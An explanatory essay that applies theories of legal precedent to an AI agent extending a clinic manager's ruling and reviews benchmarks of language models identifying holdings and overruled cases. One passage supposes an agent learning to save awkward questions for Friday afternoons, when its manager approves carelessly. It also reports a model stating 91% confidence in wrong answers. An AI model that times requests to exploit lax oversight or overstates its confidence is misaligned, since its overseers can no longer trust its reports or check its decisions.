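Adam Rigoni accepts most of Horty's theory but amends it for rulings more complicated than a single reason and a result, including decisions that rest on several independent grounds. In a 2012 American case about a yacht basin, a trial judge awarded lawyers' fees on three grounds, each sufficient alone, and the appeal court rejected all three. If a case could have only one reason, the three grounds would form a single joint reason, and the appeal court would have needed to reject only one part of it. Rigoni therefore allows a case to contain several reasons, each of which outranks everything on the losing side.

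This matters for the reply "We can't confirm who he is, and nobody has asked the patient." If the manager meant two separate reasons, the agent must refuse the second email because the sender is still unidentified, and the phone call because nobody has consulted the patient. If the manager meant one joint reason, the reply doesn't require either refusal. The agent would do well to ask which the manager meant.

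Rigoni's next amendment concerns rulings that set a test for future cases. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered two state laws that gave public money to religious schools. It announced that such a law must have a secular purpose, must not primarily advance or inhibit religion, and must not excessively entangle government with religion. The laws had a secular purpose but failed on entanglement, and the Court did not decide whether they primarily advanced religion. Under Horty's definitions, only the entanglement would count as a reason, although lawyers treated the whole test as binding. Rigoni would let a case also establish reasons that were not present in its own facts, with the same force as the reason that was present.

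He concedes that this makes holdings harder to distinguish from dicta. That matters less at the clinic, because the manager can give instructions at any time. A reply such as "Refuse if we can't identify them, or if the patient has objected" would be a useful test, even though the son's email raised only the first point.

He also separates simple facts from the more abstract reasons they support. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed police officers to search someone for weapons if they reasonably believed the person was armed and dangerous. In *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), it decided that a bulge in a man's jacket was enough for an officer to conclude that the man was armed. That settled how one of the conditions in *Terry* could be met, and later courts could rely on it whatever else was in dispute. The clinic's agent could likewise ask the manager to rule on whether a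 call from a number on file confirms who is calling. The answer would apply to the son's call and to later ones, whatever information the callers wanted.

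## What a ruling implies for cases outside its holding

Under the reason model, the clinic ruling leaves the son's phone call and the ambulance crew's request open. A court in the agent's position would usually look for an analogy to the precedent rather than set it aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court follows a precedent because the two cases are the same, and argues by analogy because the later case is only similar.

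In *Mayle v. United States* (2018), the plaintiff claimed that putting the national motto, "In God We Trust", on money forced people to take part in a religious practice. The Supreme Court had already held that prayer at a public meeting does not force religion on the audience. That holding did not cover money, but a federal appeals court reasoned from it that if a prayer doesn't force religion on people, a motto on a coin hardly could, and it rejected the claim.

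Several leading theorists deny that arguments by analogy have any legal force. Alexander writes that analogy has "absolutely no role to play" when common-law courts decide from precedent, and Raz thought that judges have no legal duty to use it. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, replies that judges often say that an analogy to a binding case compels their decision, and sets out a theory of how it could.

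### Enactment force and gravitational force

Capps borrows two terms from Ronald Dworkin, using "enactment force" for a precedent's effect on the cases its holding covers and "gravitational force" for its influence on cases outside the holding.

According to Dworkin, a precedent's gravitational force, meaning its influence on cases outside its holding, comes from the moral principles that justify it. A judge looks for the principles that best justify the legal system's past decisions, weighing how many of those decisions the principles fit against how plausible the principles are in themselves. If the best principles cannot justify a past decision, the judge treats it as a mistake. Lower courts must still apply that decision to the cases it covers, but it loses its gravitational force.

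Capps keeps the two forces and drops both the moral theory and the exception for mistakes. On his Holistic Theory, a judge respects a precedent by treating its holding as true, for the purpose of deciding the case at hand, and revising every other belief to fit. He compares the judge to someone who thinks a faculty meeting starts at noon, lasts an hour and ends at one. If that person learns that it starts at half past twelve, they also have to give up their belief about its length or its end time, whichever they hold less firmly.

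The judge does not have to believe the holding. Capps describes the exercise as a pretence and contrasts it with a legislature amending a statute. An amendment changes one rule without giving anyone a reason to rethink the rest of the law, but people who discover they were wrong about a rule all along do have such a reason.

### From searches to soldiers

Capps works out the theory with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. A person's priors are their credences before new information arrives. When a rational person learns that something is true, they lower their credence in every possibility that conflicts with it to zero, then scale up the others in proportion until the total is 1 again. Capps offers this process, called Bayesian updating, as an ideal, not as a description of how judges think.

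His example is a federal trial judge in 1971. A plaintiff is suing because the government quartered soldiers in her home, in violation of the Third Amendment. She can succeed only if the amendment itself gives her a right to sue, which lawyers call an implied cause of action. The Supreme Court is about to decide in *Bivens* whether the Fourth Amendment, on searches and seizures, contains such a right. The trial judge doubts that any amendment does, but thinks that if one does, they probably all do.

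| Which amendments give a right to sue | Before *Bivens* | After *Bivens* |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth and Third | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Fourth only | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Third only | 0.05 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0 |

In *Bivens*, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment gives a right to sue, which eliminates the last two rows. The remaining 0.10 and 0.05 keep their two-to-one ratio and become 0.67 and 0.33. The judge's confidence in a Third Amendment right therefore rises from 0.15 (0.10 plus 0.05) to 0.67. The judge should have dismissed the suit before *Bivens* but must now let it go ahead because the figure is above one half, even though *Bivens* did not involve soldiers.

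Another ruling can reverse the effect. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives no right to sue over retaliation for speech. Capps spreads the same judge's priors over eight possibilities, and only two are compatible with both rulings. The judge had given 0.04 to the possibility that only the Fourth Amendment gives a right to sue, and 0.01 to the possibility that the Fourth and Third do but the First does not. Given both rulings, these probabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.20, so the probability of a Third Amendment right falls from 0.67 to 0.20.

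A ruling with reasons gives later judges more to update on than its result alone. So far the judge has used only the answers. On one plausible reading, the majority in *Egbert* also relied on the general premise that, outside the contexts where the Court has already found a right to sue, no amendment contains one unless there is some special reason why Congress could not create it. If the judge must also accept that premise, the Third Amendment claim has almost no chance of succeeding. Capps doesn't calculate the probability, since the table would need 32 columns, but it would clearly fall.

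A ruling can affect later cases even when the judges don't agree on the reasons for it. The Supreme Court once reversed an extra payment to lawyers who had taken a case at the risk of losing it, but no majority agreed on why. In *King v. Palmer* (1991), a federal appeals court concluded that it could no longer allow such payments routinely. It saw no practical way to allow them only sometimes, so it stopped allowing them. Capps supposes that the judges began 90% confident that the payment in their own case was right and ended 10% confident. Similarly, "Don't tell him" without a reason is some evidence about requests that the order doesn't cover. The strength of that evidence depends on which explanations for the refusal the agent already finds likely.

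Capps also considers a weaker version of the theory, in which a judge treats a holding as probably true and the new credence is one half plus half the old one. The judge in the *Bivens* example would then be 0.575 confident in a Fourth Amendment right and only 0.408 confident in a Third Amendment right, and would dismiss the suit after all. Capps doubts that the law works this way, partly because courts must follow a binding precedent within its holding even on questions where the law demands more than a bare probability. That is a good reason for certainty inside the holding, but it is less persuasive outside it, where an agent might sensibly allow for the manager having answered in a hurry.

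### Two agents and one ruling

If the effect of a ruling depends on priors, people with different priors will extend it differently. Capps considers this a merit of the theory because it explains why judges who disagree about politics so often disagree about precedents without any of them being dishonest.

In *McConnell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a federal law that stopped corporations from campaigning for or against candidates shortly before an election. In *Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), a corporation wanted to mention a candidate while taking a position on a political issue. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito distinguished *McConnell* and found for the corporation. Justices Breyer and Ginsburg joined a dissent arguing that the Court had in effect overruled *McConnell*.

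Capps shows how both pairs could have been following *McConnell*. He supposes that, before taking *McConnell* into account, each pair saw a 12% chance that the Constitution protects corporate speech about issues but not corporate campaigning. Roberts and Alito saw only an 8% chance that it protects neither, while Breyer and Ginsburg saw a 70% chance. *McConnell* rules out every possibility in which the Constitution protects campaigning. Roberts and Alito are then 60% confident that it protects speech about issues, and Breyer and Ginsburg are 15% confident.

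Capps made up these figures, so they show only that good faith is possible. Some set of priors would excuse nearly any decision to extend a precedent or refuse to extend it. A few years later, the Court struck down a federal limit on corporate political spending in *Citizens United*, and Montana's highest court then upheld a similar state law. This time Roberts and Alito thought the lower court had defied the precedent, while Breyer and Ginsburg thought the court might well have respected it. Capps supposes that the Montana judges had a prior of 0.97 that their own state's law was valid. *Citizens United* would have reduced that only to 0.75, because they would have found it easier to believe that something was peculiar to the federal law than that both laws were invalid. Anyone reading their judgment would find it hard to tell whether they had reasoned this way or had simply refused to accept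 the precedent.

The same thing can happen at the clinic when the son calls from a number on file and two agents have both read the manager's refusal of his email. One agent generally believes people are who they claim to be, while the other is wary. Neither regards the number as conclusive. The figures are invented.

| Whom the clinic should refuse | Trusting agent, before | Trusting agent, after | Wary agent, before | Wary agent, after |
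|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the email nor the call | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The email only | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| The call only | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Both agents treat the manager's refusal as correct and both do the arithmetic properly. The trusting agent's confidence that it should refuse the call rises from 0.08 to 0.33, so it gives the son the date. The wary agent's confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.86, so it refuses. (The daughter and the stranger cause less trouble, because the ruling applies to them *a fortiori* whatever the agent believed beforehand.)

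Now suppose the manager refused the son because a fraudster had recently talked the clinic out of a patient's details, and the manager wanted the agent to stop taking people at their word. The trusting agent becomes more careful, but not enough to change what it does. It finds it more plausible that emails are a special case than that it has been too trusting in general, so how far it extends the ruling depends on the belief the manager meant to correct.

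Capps acknowledges that his theory covers what judges should do given their priors, and that whether those priors are good is a separate question. Appeals give courts some protection against bad priors, as when the Supreme Court reversed the Montana court. The clinic's manager can't inspect an agent's priors, which come largely from its training. Other clinics that use the same model are likely to get the same misreading.

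The manager can address this by giving reasons. Suppose the reply had included "Anyone can fake being family." The trusting agent has to treat that as true too, and callers can fake a number about as easily as a family connection. Perhaps only 0.02 of the 0.12 it gave to refusing the email alone is compatible with the new sentence, but all of the 0.06 it gave to refusing both remains. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent refuses the call.

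An agent's priors could do more damage if they also influenced how it read the holding. Capps usually assumes that a judge can identify the holding first and update afterwards. But he says that a defender of his theory could let the judge "peek ahead" and, of two plausible readings, choose the one that would disturb the judge's other beliefs less. A trusting agent that did this would, because of its trust, both choose a narrow holding and extend it only a short way. The theory also doesn't resolve Julius Stone's problem of how generally to describe a decision. Capps sets that problem aside, but suspects it is the more serious one for anyone who thinks that precedents have definite consequences.

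### How uncertainty grows with distance

Even an agent with sensible priors should become less sure as requests become less like the son's. Callander and Clark (2017) model mathematically how fast this happens in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*.

The running example is police searches. All possible searches lie along a line, with similar ones close together, and *p* is a search's position. Each search has a legal outcome, ψ(*p*), which is a score for how acceptable the search is. Courts should permit a search that scores zero or more and exclude one that scores less. When the highest court hears a case, it learns the exact score and publishes it. Lower courts know only the scores of decided cases and have to estimate the others.

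Between decided cases, Callander and Clark let the score wander like a Brownian motion, a random path made up of countless tiny independent steps. The path has a drift, μ, which is the average change in the score per unit of distance, and a variance, σ², which measures how erratic it is. For a new case *p* that lies beyond the last decided case, *r*, the lower court's estimate is:

- expected score = ψ(*r*) + μ(*p* − *r*)
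- variance of the estimate = |*p* − *r*| σ²

The variance is zero at the decided case and grows in proportion to distance from it, without limit. A typical error is the square root of the variance, so it doubles when the new case is four times as far away.

Suppose there is no drift, σ² is 1 and the decided search scored 2. One unit away, there is about a 2% chance that the correct verdict is the opposite of the ruling. The chance rises to about 16% at four units and 31% at sixteen. If the decided search had scored only 0.5, the chance would be about 31% at one unit. A clear case is therefore a guide to many more cases than a borderline one with the same verdict.

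The agent does not know whether the manager found the son's case obvious or hesitated over it. In the model, lower courts see the score of each decided case, but "Don't tell him" reveals only which side of the line the case fell on. The agent could ask, "Was that a close call?"

A second ruling on the far side of the new case reduces the uncertainty. If *l* and *r* are the nearest decided cases on either side, the expected score lies on a straight line between theirs, and the variance is (*p* − *l*)(*r* − *p*)σ² / (*r* − *l*). If the decided cases are four units apart, the variance halfway between them is σ², compared with 2σ² if only one of them had been decided. But two refusals do not guarantee that a case between them deserves a refusal, because the path may cross zero and come back. Exceptions to legal rules arise this way in the model.

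Callander and Clark also ask which case the highest court should hear next. When precedents lie on only one side, the court should usually choose a case further out, where it already expects the opposite verdict, rather than one that could go either way. Knowing that case's score helps lower courts with everything in between. An agent choosing a question for the manager could do the same. It might ask about the son coming to the front desk with a passport, where it expects a yes, and then use that answer and the earlier ruling to judge the phone call.

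The model leaves out some of the agent's difficulties. The clinic's requests don't fit on one line, because the ambulance crew's request differs from the son's in urgency, in the information wanted and in who is asking. Callander and Clark also assume that lower courts know the drift, and acknowledge that real ones may not. With a single ruling, every new request lies beyond the last decided case, so the agent's estimate always depends on the drift. The agent therefore still relies on a prior, a belief about how cases change as their facts change that it held before the manager said anything.

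Lower courts in the model also have to decide every case that comes to them, so their best policy is to follow the expected score however uncertain it is. The clinic's agent can ask instead, and it has more reason to ask when the variance is larger.

### Treating the ruling as true or predicting the manager

An agent that applies a ruling beyond its holding could ask what the clinic should do about the new request, assuming the manager was right about the son, or it could ask what the manager would say about the new request. Callander and Clark don't need to separate these questions because they assume that all their courts want the same thing and that the highest court never gets a score wrong, but managers do make mistakes.

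Suppose the manager had written, "Don't tell him. The law doesn't let us give dates to family," but no such law exists. A taxi firm phones to ask when it should collect the patient. The holding covers only family, but a law that kept the date from a patient's own son would hardly allow the clinic to tell a taxi driver, so an agent that treats the ruling as true refuses. An agent that predicts the manager's answer gives the time, because the manager hears receptionists give taxi firms collection times every day and has never objected.

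Judges sometimes extend rulings they think are wrong. In *McNeal v. LeBlanc* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned by analogy from one of its earlier decisions to decide whether a supervisor could be liable for failing to train staff. Two of the three facts behind the earlier decision were present again. Judges Duncan and Jones called that decision mistaken and asked the full court to reconsider it, but agreed that it required the result. Capps treats this as evidence against Dworkin, who would have given a mistaken precedent no force beyond its holding. He cites three other similar opinions and describes his survey as preliminary. A sceptic could answer that the same legal standard governed both *McNeal* and the earlier case, so the judges may have thought they were simply applying it again.

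A judge who faces a case close to a mistaken precedent has to either spread the mistake or draw an arbitrary line. Capps would have the judge do whatever would be right if the precedent were correct, which means extending it in some cases and not in others. In the taxi firm's case, this would spread the mistake. Under Dworkin's approach, the agent would keep refusing the son but answer the taxi firm. That result is better here, but the approach relies on the agent to decide which rulings were mistakes.

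The agent can instead tell the manager that the law doesn't exist. The manager might reply, "You're right, but we've already told him no, so leave it." The agent should then keep refusing the son but stop using the refusal as a guide to other cases. Capps thinks lower courts should do the same when a higher court admits an error but keeps the decision because people rely on it. *Bivens* may be an example. In 2017 the Supreme Court rejected the approach behind it and warned against extending it, but kept the right to sue over searches.

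Predicting the manager's next answer works badly when that answer would be careless. Suppose the agent has noticed that the manager approves almost anything on Friday afternoons to clear the inbox, and the son phones on a Friday afternoon. An agent that goes by prediction gives him the date, while one that treats the refusal of his email as correct has to consider whether a phone number on file is any better proof of identity. The predicting agent may also learn to save awkward questions for Friday afternoons, when the manager is more likely to say yes.

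Lower courts can be similarly tempted to guess how higher courts will rule. Capps classes the fear of reversal as pressure from outside the law. The legal scholar Nina Varsava gives prediction a limited role, proposing that courts aim for coherence with the decisions they expect in future as well as with past ones.

The two questions are most useful to the clinic's agent when it asks both. If assuming the manager was right and predicting what the manager would say lead to different answers, either the ruling contains a mistake or the manager's next answer probably will. The agent should then ask the manager and explain why the answers differ, leaving this until Monday morning if the patient can wait.

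## How well language models identify what a case decided

An agent that misreads what the manager decided cannot sensibly extend or distinguish the clinic ruling. Many AI agents run on language models, and researchers have tested how well these models read court judgments. Judgments are much longer and more formal than the manager's reply, but the tests show where models make mistakes in identifying what was decided.

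### Do the facts or the reasons predict the next case?

Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *What About the Precedent*, turned the dispute about what binds into a measurement. They compared Goodhart's view, that a precedent consists of its facts and its result, with the view that the judge's reasoning binds, which they attribute to Lord Halsbury. (The label fits loosely, since it was Halsbury who warned in *Quinn v Leatham* that the facts of a case qualify the judge's words.)

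The researchers used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which set out the facts and the legal arguments under separate headings. They trained neural networks on 7,627 cases to predict which Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state had violated, and tested them on 982 others. One network received only the facts of the new case. A second also received the facts and outcomes of the precedents that the court cited, and a third received the new case's facts with the precedents' arguments and outcomes.

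Valvoda and colleagues compared the networks by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is:

- mutual information = uncertainty given the new case's facts − uncertainty given those facts and the precedents

They estimated each uncertainty from how much probability a network gave to what the court actually decided. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. The new facts alone left 2.99 nats. Adding the precedents' facts reduced this to 2.81, a gain of 0.18 nats or 6%, while adding their arguments reduced it to 2.68, a gain of 0.31 nats or 10%. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 for arguments, but its results table gives 0.31.)

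Arguments did better overall, but not for every Article. The table shows how much of the uncertainty each kind of information removed.

| Article | Precedents' facts | Precedents' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 2: right to life | 22% | 15% |
| 3: torture | 10% | 17% |
| 4: slavery and forced labour | 71% | 39% |
| 9: thought, conscience and religion | 23% | none |
| 10: expression | 2% | 20% |
| 11: assembly and association | 24% | none |

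Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to build a workable legal test for the vaguer rights, and so look for precedents with similar facts. The right to life, for instance, has several exceptions and raises hard questions about when life begins and ends, while the ban on torture has no exceptions. Their explanation is only a guess, because there were too few cases under each Article for conclusive significance tests.

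The comparison is also a rough test of Goodhart's theory. Goodhart took the material facts from the judge's opinion, whereas the facts section of these judgments contains the applicant's whole story. The arguments section then repeats the facts that mattered, as *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) points out. In that study, a search system found relevant precedents more reliably from the reasoning section alone than from the facts section or the whole judgment. The arguments' success may therefore partly support Goodhart's theory. The networks in the 2021 study also read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of the precedent material, so they missed much of what the judges wrote.

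This experiment shows that anyone building a system to predict the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights should give it the reasoning as well as the facts. But even a perfect version of the experiment would not show which parts of a ruling are binding. Judges may repeat a colleague's dictum in case after case, which makes it an excellent predictor, although nobody has to follow it. The court also has no formal doctrine of stare decisis.

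### Choosing the holding from a list

*When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) introduced CaseHOLD, which was for several years the standard test of whether a model could identify a holding. It has more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions. American judges often follow a citation with a short summary in brackets, such as "(holding that ...)". Each question shows a passage from a judgment with one of these summaries removed, and the model must pick the missing summary from five options. The four wrong options are real holdings from other citations, with similar wording.

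In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) ran eight models on the 5,314 test questions. GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 score of 0.744. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is close to the share of correct answers here. One question that all eight models answered correctly involved the Coast Guard's power to search ships, and only one of its five options mentioned the high seas.

CaseHOLD covers only a small part of a lawyer's task, as that question shows. The model doesn't see the judgment itself, only a passage by a later judge who has already worked out what the case decided. Because the wrong options come from other cases, the model never has to choose between a narrow and a broad statement of the same holding. A question in this style about the clinic ruling would offer "do not give appointment dates to people the clinic cannot identify" alongside four rules on other subjects.

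CaseHOLD also always includes the right answer among its options, which an agent searching old rulings can't count on. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) replaced the right holding in 1,670 of the test questions with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these" to every question. He tested six ordinary language models and four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text.

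Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88% of the original questions right. When the right holding was not among the options, it chose a wrong one 38% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Luna and 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Jev, the most cautious decision model, chose a wrong one 30% of the time, but it also answered "none of these" to 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. Demir used low reasoning settings, so these models may be able to score higher.

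At the clinic, the equivalent mistake would be to apply the nearest old ruling to a request that no ruling covers. The agent might not notice the mistake. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When none of the holdings was right and it chose one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

It helped more to accept Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed. When Demir did this, the share of questions with a wrong holding fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A clinic would probably accept that trade-off for patient records, but perhaps not for lower-stakes questions, such as those about parking.

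### Checking a holding against the judgment

Models do much better when they have the whole judgment and only need to check a claim about it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a test called PARCEL from 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals. A language model wrote accurate one-line claims about each decision, then altered them. Some alterations changed a holding's scope, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", and others attributed the majority's holding to the dissenting judges. Seven models classified each of 3,396 claims as supported by the decision, contradicted by it, or neither.

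The strongest models reached 97% accuracy. They were better at identifying claims that the decision contradicted than claims it merely failed to support. Accuracy fell most when the claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited.

These results are encouraging for an agent checking its summary of a ruling before relying on it. But PARCEL includes only claims with definite labels, so it doesn't test the hardest questions about holdings, which have no definite answer. In 1932, for example, nobody could have labelled the claim that *Donoghue* covers soap as supported or contradicted, because the judges described the category of goods in several ways.

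A benchmark's definition of a holding can also favour one theory. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used a model to extract holdings from lawyers' written arguments. Their instructions to the model define a holding as a sentence that states a general legal rule, and list "must" and "requires" as signs of one. Descriptions of an outcome, such as "affirming" or "reversing", do not count. This definition is close to the classical theory. It may work well for lawyers' arguments, but in the manager's reply it would pick out only the dictum about test results.

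The benchmark in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also covers mistakes about what a real source contains. Liu and colleagues found that even agentic checkers were weakest on wrong page references and misrepresented content.

### Telling a holding from a dictum

There seems to be no published test of whether current models can tell a holding from a dictum. The nearest test is a task from the LegalBench collection, which *Thomson* (2026) describes. A model sorts 367 paragraphs from American appeal decisions into facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and decree. A dictum could appear under "rule" or "analysis", so a model could sort every paragraph correctly without recognising any dicta.

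In *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible*, Chih (2025) trained classifiers to find three kinds of passage in criminal judgments: statements of the court's legal view, its assessment of the evidence, and its application of the law to the facts. The classifiers were about 70% accurate in preliminary experiments. Chih used ChatGLM2, a much older model than those in Demir's tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

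This is difficult partly because lawyers' own tests give different answers, as they do for a ruling with two sufficient reasons. A fair test of a model would have to use only remarks that every theory classifies the same way, or name the theory the model should apply. The cases in which Klein and Devins found a lower court rejecting a statement as dictum would be a useful start, although some of those courts may have had other motives.

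### Recognising an overruled precedent

An agent also has to notice when a ruling no longer applies. Early tests of this were easy. In *LegalBench* (2023), a model only has to identify whether a short excerpt overrules an earlier decision.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text instead. They collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. The later opinions had a median length of 17,607 words. Five models had to name the overruled case, confirm the overruling when given the names of both cases, and reject the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one.

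| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

The perfect scores in the last column mean less than they seem to, because the right answer was always "false". In the middle column, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times when it only had to confirm the name of the overruled case, although it had correctly named the case 173 times out of 236 when asked for it. GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown" but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. The way a manager words a question could therefore affect the answer as much as what the agent has understood.

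When models named the wrong case, they often picked another one that the opinion mentioned. Sometimes they invented an answer, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite claimed that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case. A more ordinary mistake was leaving out a case. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two precedents, but one response named only one. If the manager withdrew two rulings in one email, an agent that made this mistake would keep following one of them.

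GPT-5 correctly named the overruled case in 82% of the decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, a sample of just 17. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data that contains mostly modern legal writing. All five models date from 2025, and newer versions have replaced GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, so the scores are out of date.

Most precedents lose force more gradually, as later courts distinguish or criticise them. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well models classify later courts' treatment of a precedent, using 239 real citations. With five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 79% of the time. That is a modest result, because "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 citations, so always giving it would have scored 65%. With the finer labels that legal publishers use, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 68%.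 Experts accepted more than one label for 46 citations, so some of the difficulty comes from the labels themselves.

### Distinguishing cases by their factors

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether models could find distinctions, the differences that would justify departing from a precedent. They used artificial trade secret disputes, each described by four factors. A distinction is either a factor that helped the winning side in the precedent and is missing from the new case, or a factor found only in the new case that helps the side that lost the precedent.

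The models received a diagram that linked each factor to broader concerns, such as whether the company had tried to keep its information secret. A distinction is *significant* only if it supports a concern that nothing in the other case supports and the other side cannot play it down by pointing to a substitute. At the clinic, a passport and a number on file both bear on whether the clinic knows who is asking, so an agent could play down the difference between them.

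In the worked example, a company lost its case against a former employee because it had taken no security measures. A second company also took none, but its employee knew that the information was confidential. This difference matters because nothing in the first case suggested that the employee had been warned.

The models attempted 253 problems of each kind. In the last column, an answer counted only if the list was complete and contained nothing extra.

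| Model | Listed the distinctions | Judged one distinction | Listed all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The strict scoring explains some of the fall, but probably not all of it. Each case has four factors, so there can be at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged each one independently with 92% accuracy, it would still have got all eight right about half the time. This comparison is rough because the researchers generated separate problems for each task.

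gpt-oss-120b made an error that is typical when there are many links to follow. It treated the fact that two products were identical as a significant distinction, but missed that in the precedent, the company could make up for lacking that fact because the defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information.

Zhang and colleagues report that models consistently reasoned for longer when they were wrong. GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens on wrong answers about a single distinction and 3,081 on correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception in their figures, with slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers. Harder problems may also cause both the long reasoning and the mistakes. Still, an agent's long deliberation over whether the ambulance crew is different is not a reason to trust its answer more.

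These models are also from 2025, and the problems tested how well they could follow explicit rules through a diagram more than they tested legal judgment. So the low scores do not show that newer models would be bad at distinguishing real cases.

### Misreading a ruling and misapplying it

An agent might misread the clinic ruling as forbidding it to tell relatives anything, and then apply that rule faithfully. Or it might correctly report that the clinic does not give dates to people it cannot identify, but still give the daughter the date because she sounds sincere. CaseHOLD and PARCEL can detect only the first kind of error, misreading. The trade-secret problems gave the models the factors and rules, so they can detect only mistakes in applying them.

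A manager who checks only the agent's summary of the ruling will miss misapplication, and one who checks only its replies can miss a misreading, because a misread ruling often produces the right answer. Suppose the manager meant that the clinic must not give patient information to anyone it cannot identify, but the agent thought the clinic could give it only to the patient. The two readings would lead to different answers for only one of the five later requests, the son's phone call.

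To tell the two failures apart, the manager could have the agent state the holding and decide the five requests, then give it the correct holding and have it decide them again. If the mistakes disappear, the agent had misread the ruling, but if they remain, it cannot apply the ruling reliably even when it knows the holding.

### Famous cases and fresh rulings

Nearly all of these tests use public judgments, which may be in a model's training data along with later cases and articles that explain them. Demir checked for this with 406 of the CaseHOLD questions. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was given only the citation of a case, without the surrounding passage, it picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

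Models do not seem to depend on this knowledge when they have the passage. When Demir replaced the case names and citations with invented ones, the models' scores fell by between 0.5 and 5.7 percentage points. In Arvin's earlier version of the same check, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728. But a model could still recognize a passage it had seen in training, even with the names changed.

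Later commentary may help a model identify what a case decided more than the judgment itself does. A model that reports today what *Donoghue* decided can draw on more than ninety years of cases and textbooks that settled how broadly to read it. Lawyers who read the decision in 1932 had to work that out for themselves. The clinic's agent has to do the same with the manager's reply, because the manager gave no reasons and nobody has written about it.

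A manager's reply is easier to read in one respect, because an agent is unlikely to lose track of a few short sentences as it might of a 17,000-word opinion. Good scores on public judgments may therefore not predict how well an agent will read a new ruling. A developer could test this by collecting unpublished rulings from managers, having a model state what each one decided, and asking the managers whether it was right.

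## Systems that apply past human rulings to new cases

Some systems already apply a person's decision to cases that person never saw, most of them without stating a holding. Their designers choose what to keep from each ruling and how closely a later case must match it, and those choices determine how far the ruling extends.

### Identical content with parallel context

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about individual posts. Meta funds the Board through a trust. The Board publishes its reasons, and its decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. But the same picture may appear in many other posts that the Board has not ruled on.

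The Oversight Board's charter (2023) requires Meta to consider whether it can apply a decision to "identical content with parallel context". The Board's June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) give Meta seven days to act on the post the Board ruled on. They also require Meta to look for such identical content and to act on it promptly if Meta has the technical and operational capacity.

Bickert (2021), in *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions*, explained the procedure when she was Facebook's vice president for content policy:

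1. The policy team reads the Board's decision to work out what counts as identical content in that case.
2. The team uses the decision to define the contexts in which it should also apply.
3. The operations team works out how to find the matching posts, including new ones, and removes them or leaves them up as the Board decided.

Suppose the Board orders Facebook to remove an image that somebody posted approvingly. Facebook may then remove other posts that share the image approvingly, but it would leave up a post that condemns the image.

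This is close to Goodhart's theory, because Meta uses the Board's reasons to decide which parts of the context were material. But Meta describes the content as narrowly as it can, so the decision covers only posts with the same image or text. If a different post raises the same question about Facebook's policies, Bickert calls it "similar content", and the decision does not directly apply to it. Any recommendations from the Board go to the policy team, which may change the rules. On the classical theory, by contrast, the Board's interpretation of a policy would govern every post that raised the same question.

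A Board decision binds Meta on only a few posts. The Board applies its past decisions to many more, but treats them as less binding. Under the charter, a past decision is "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar.

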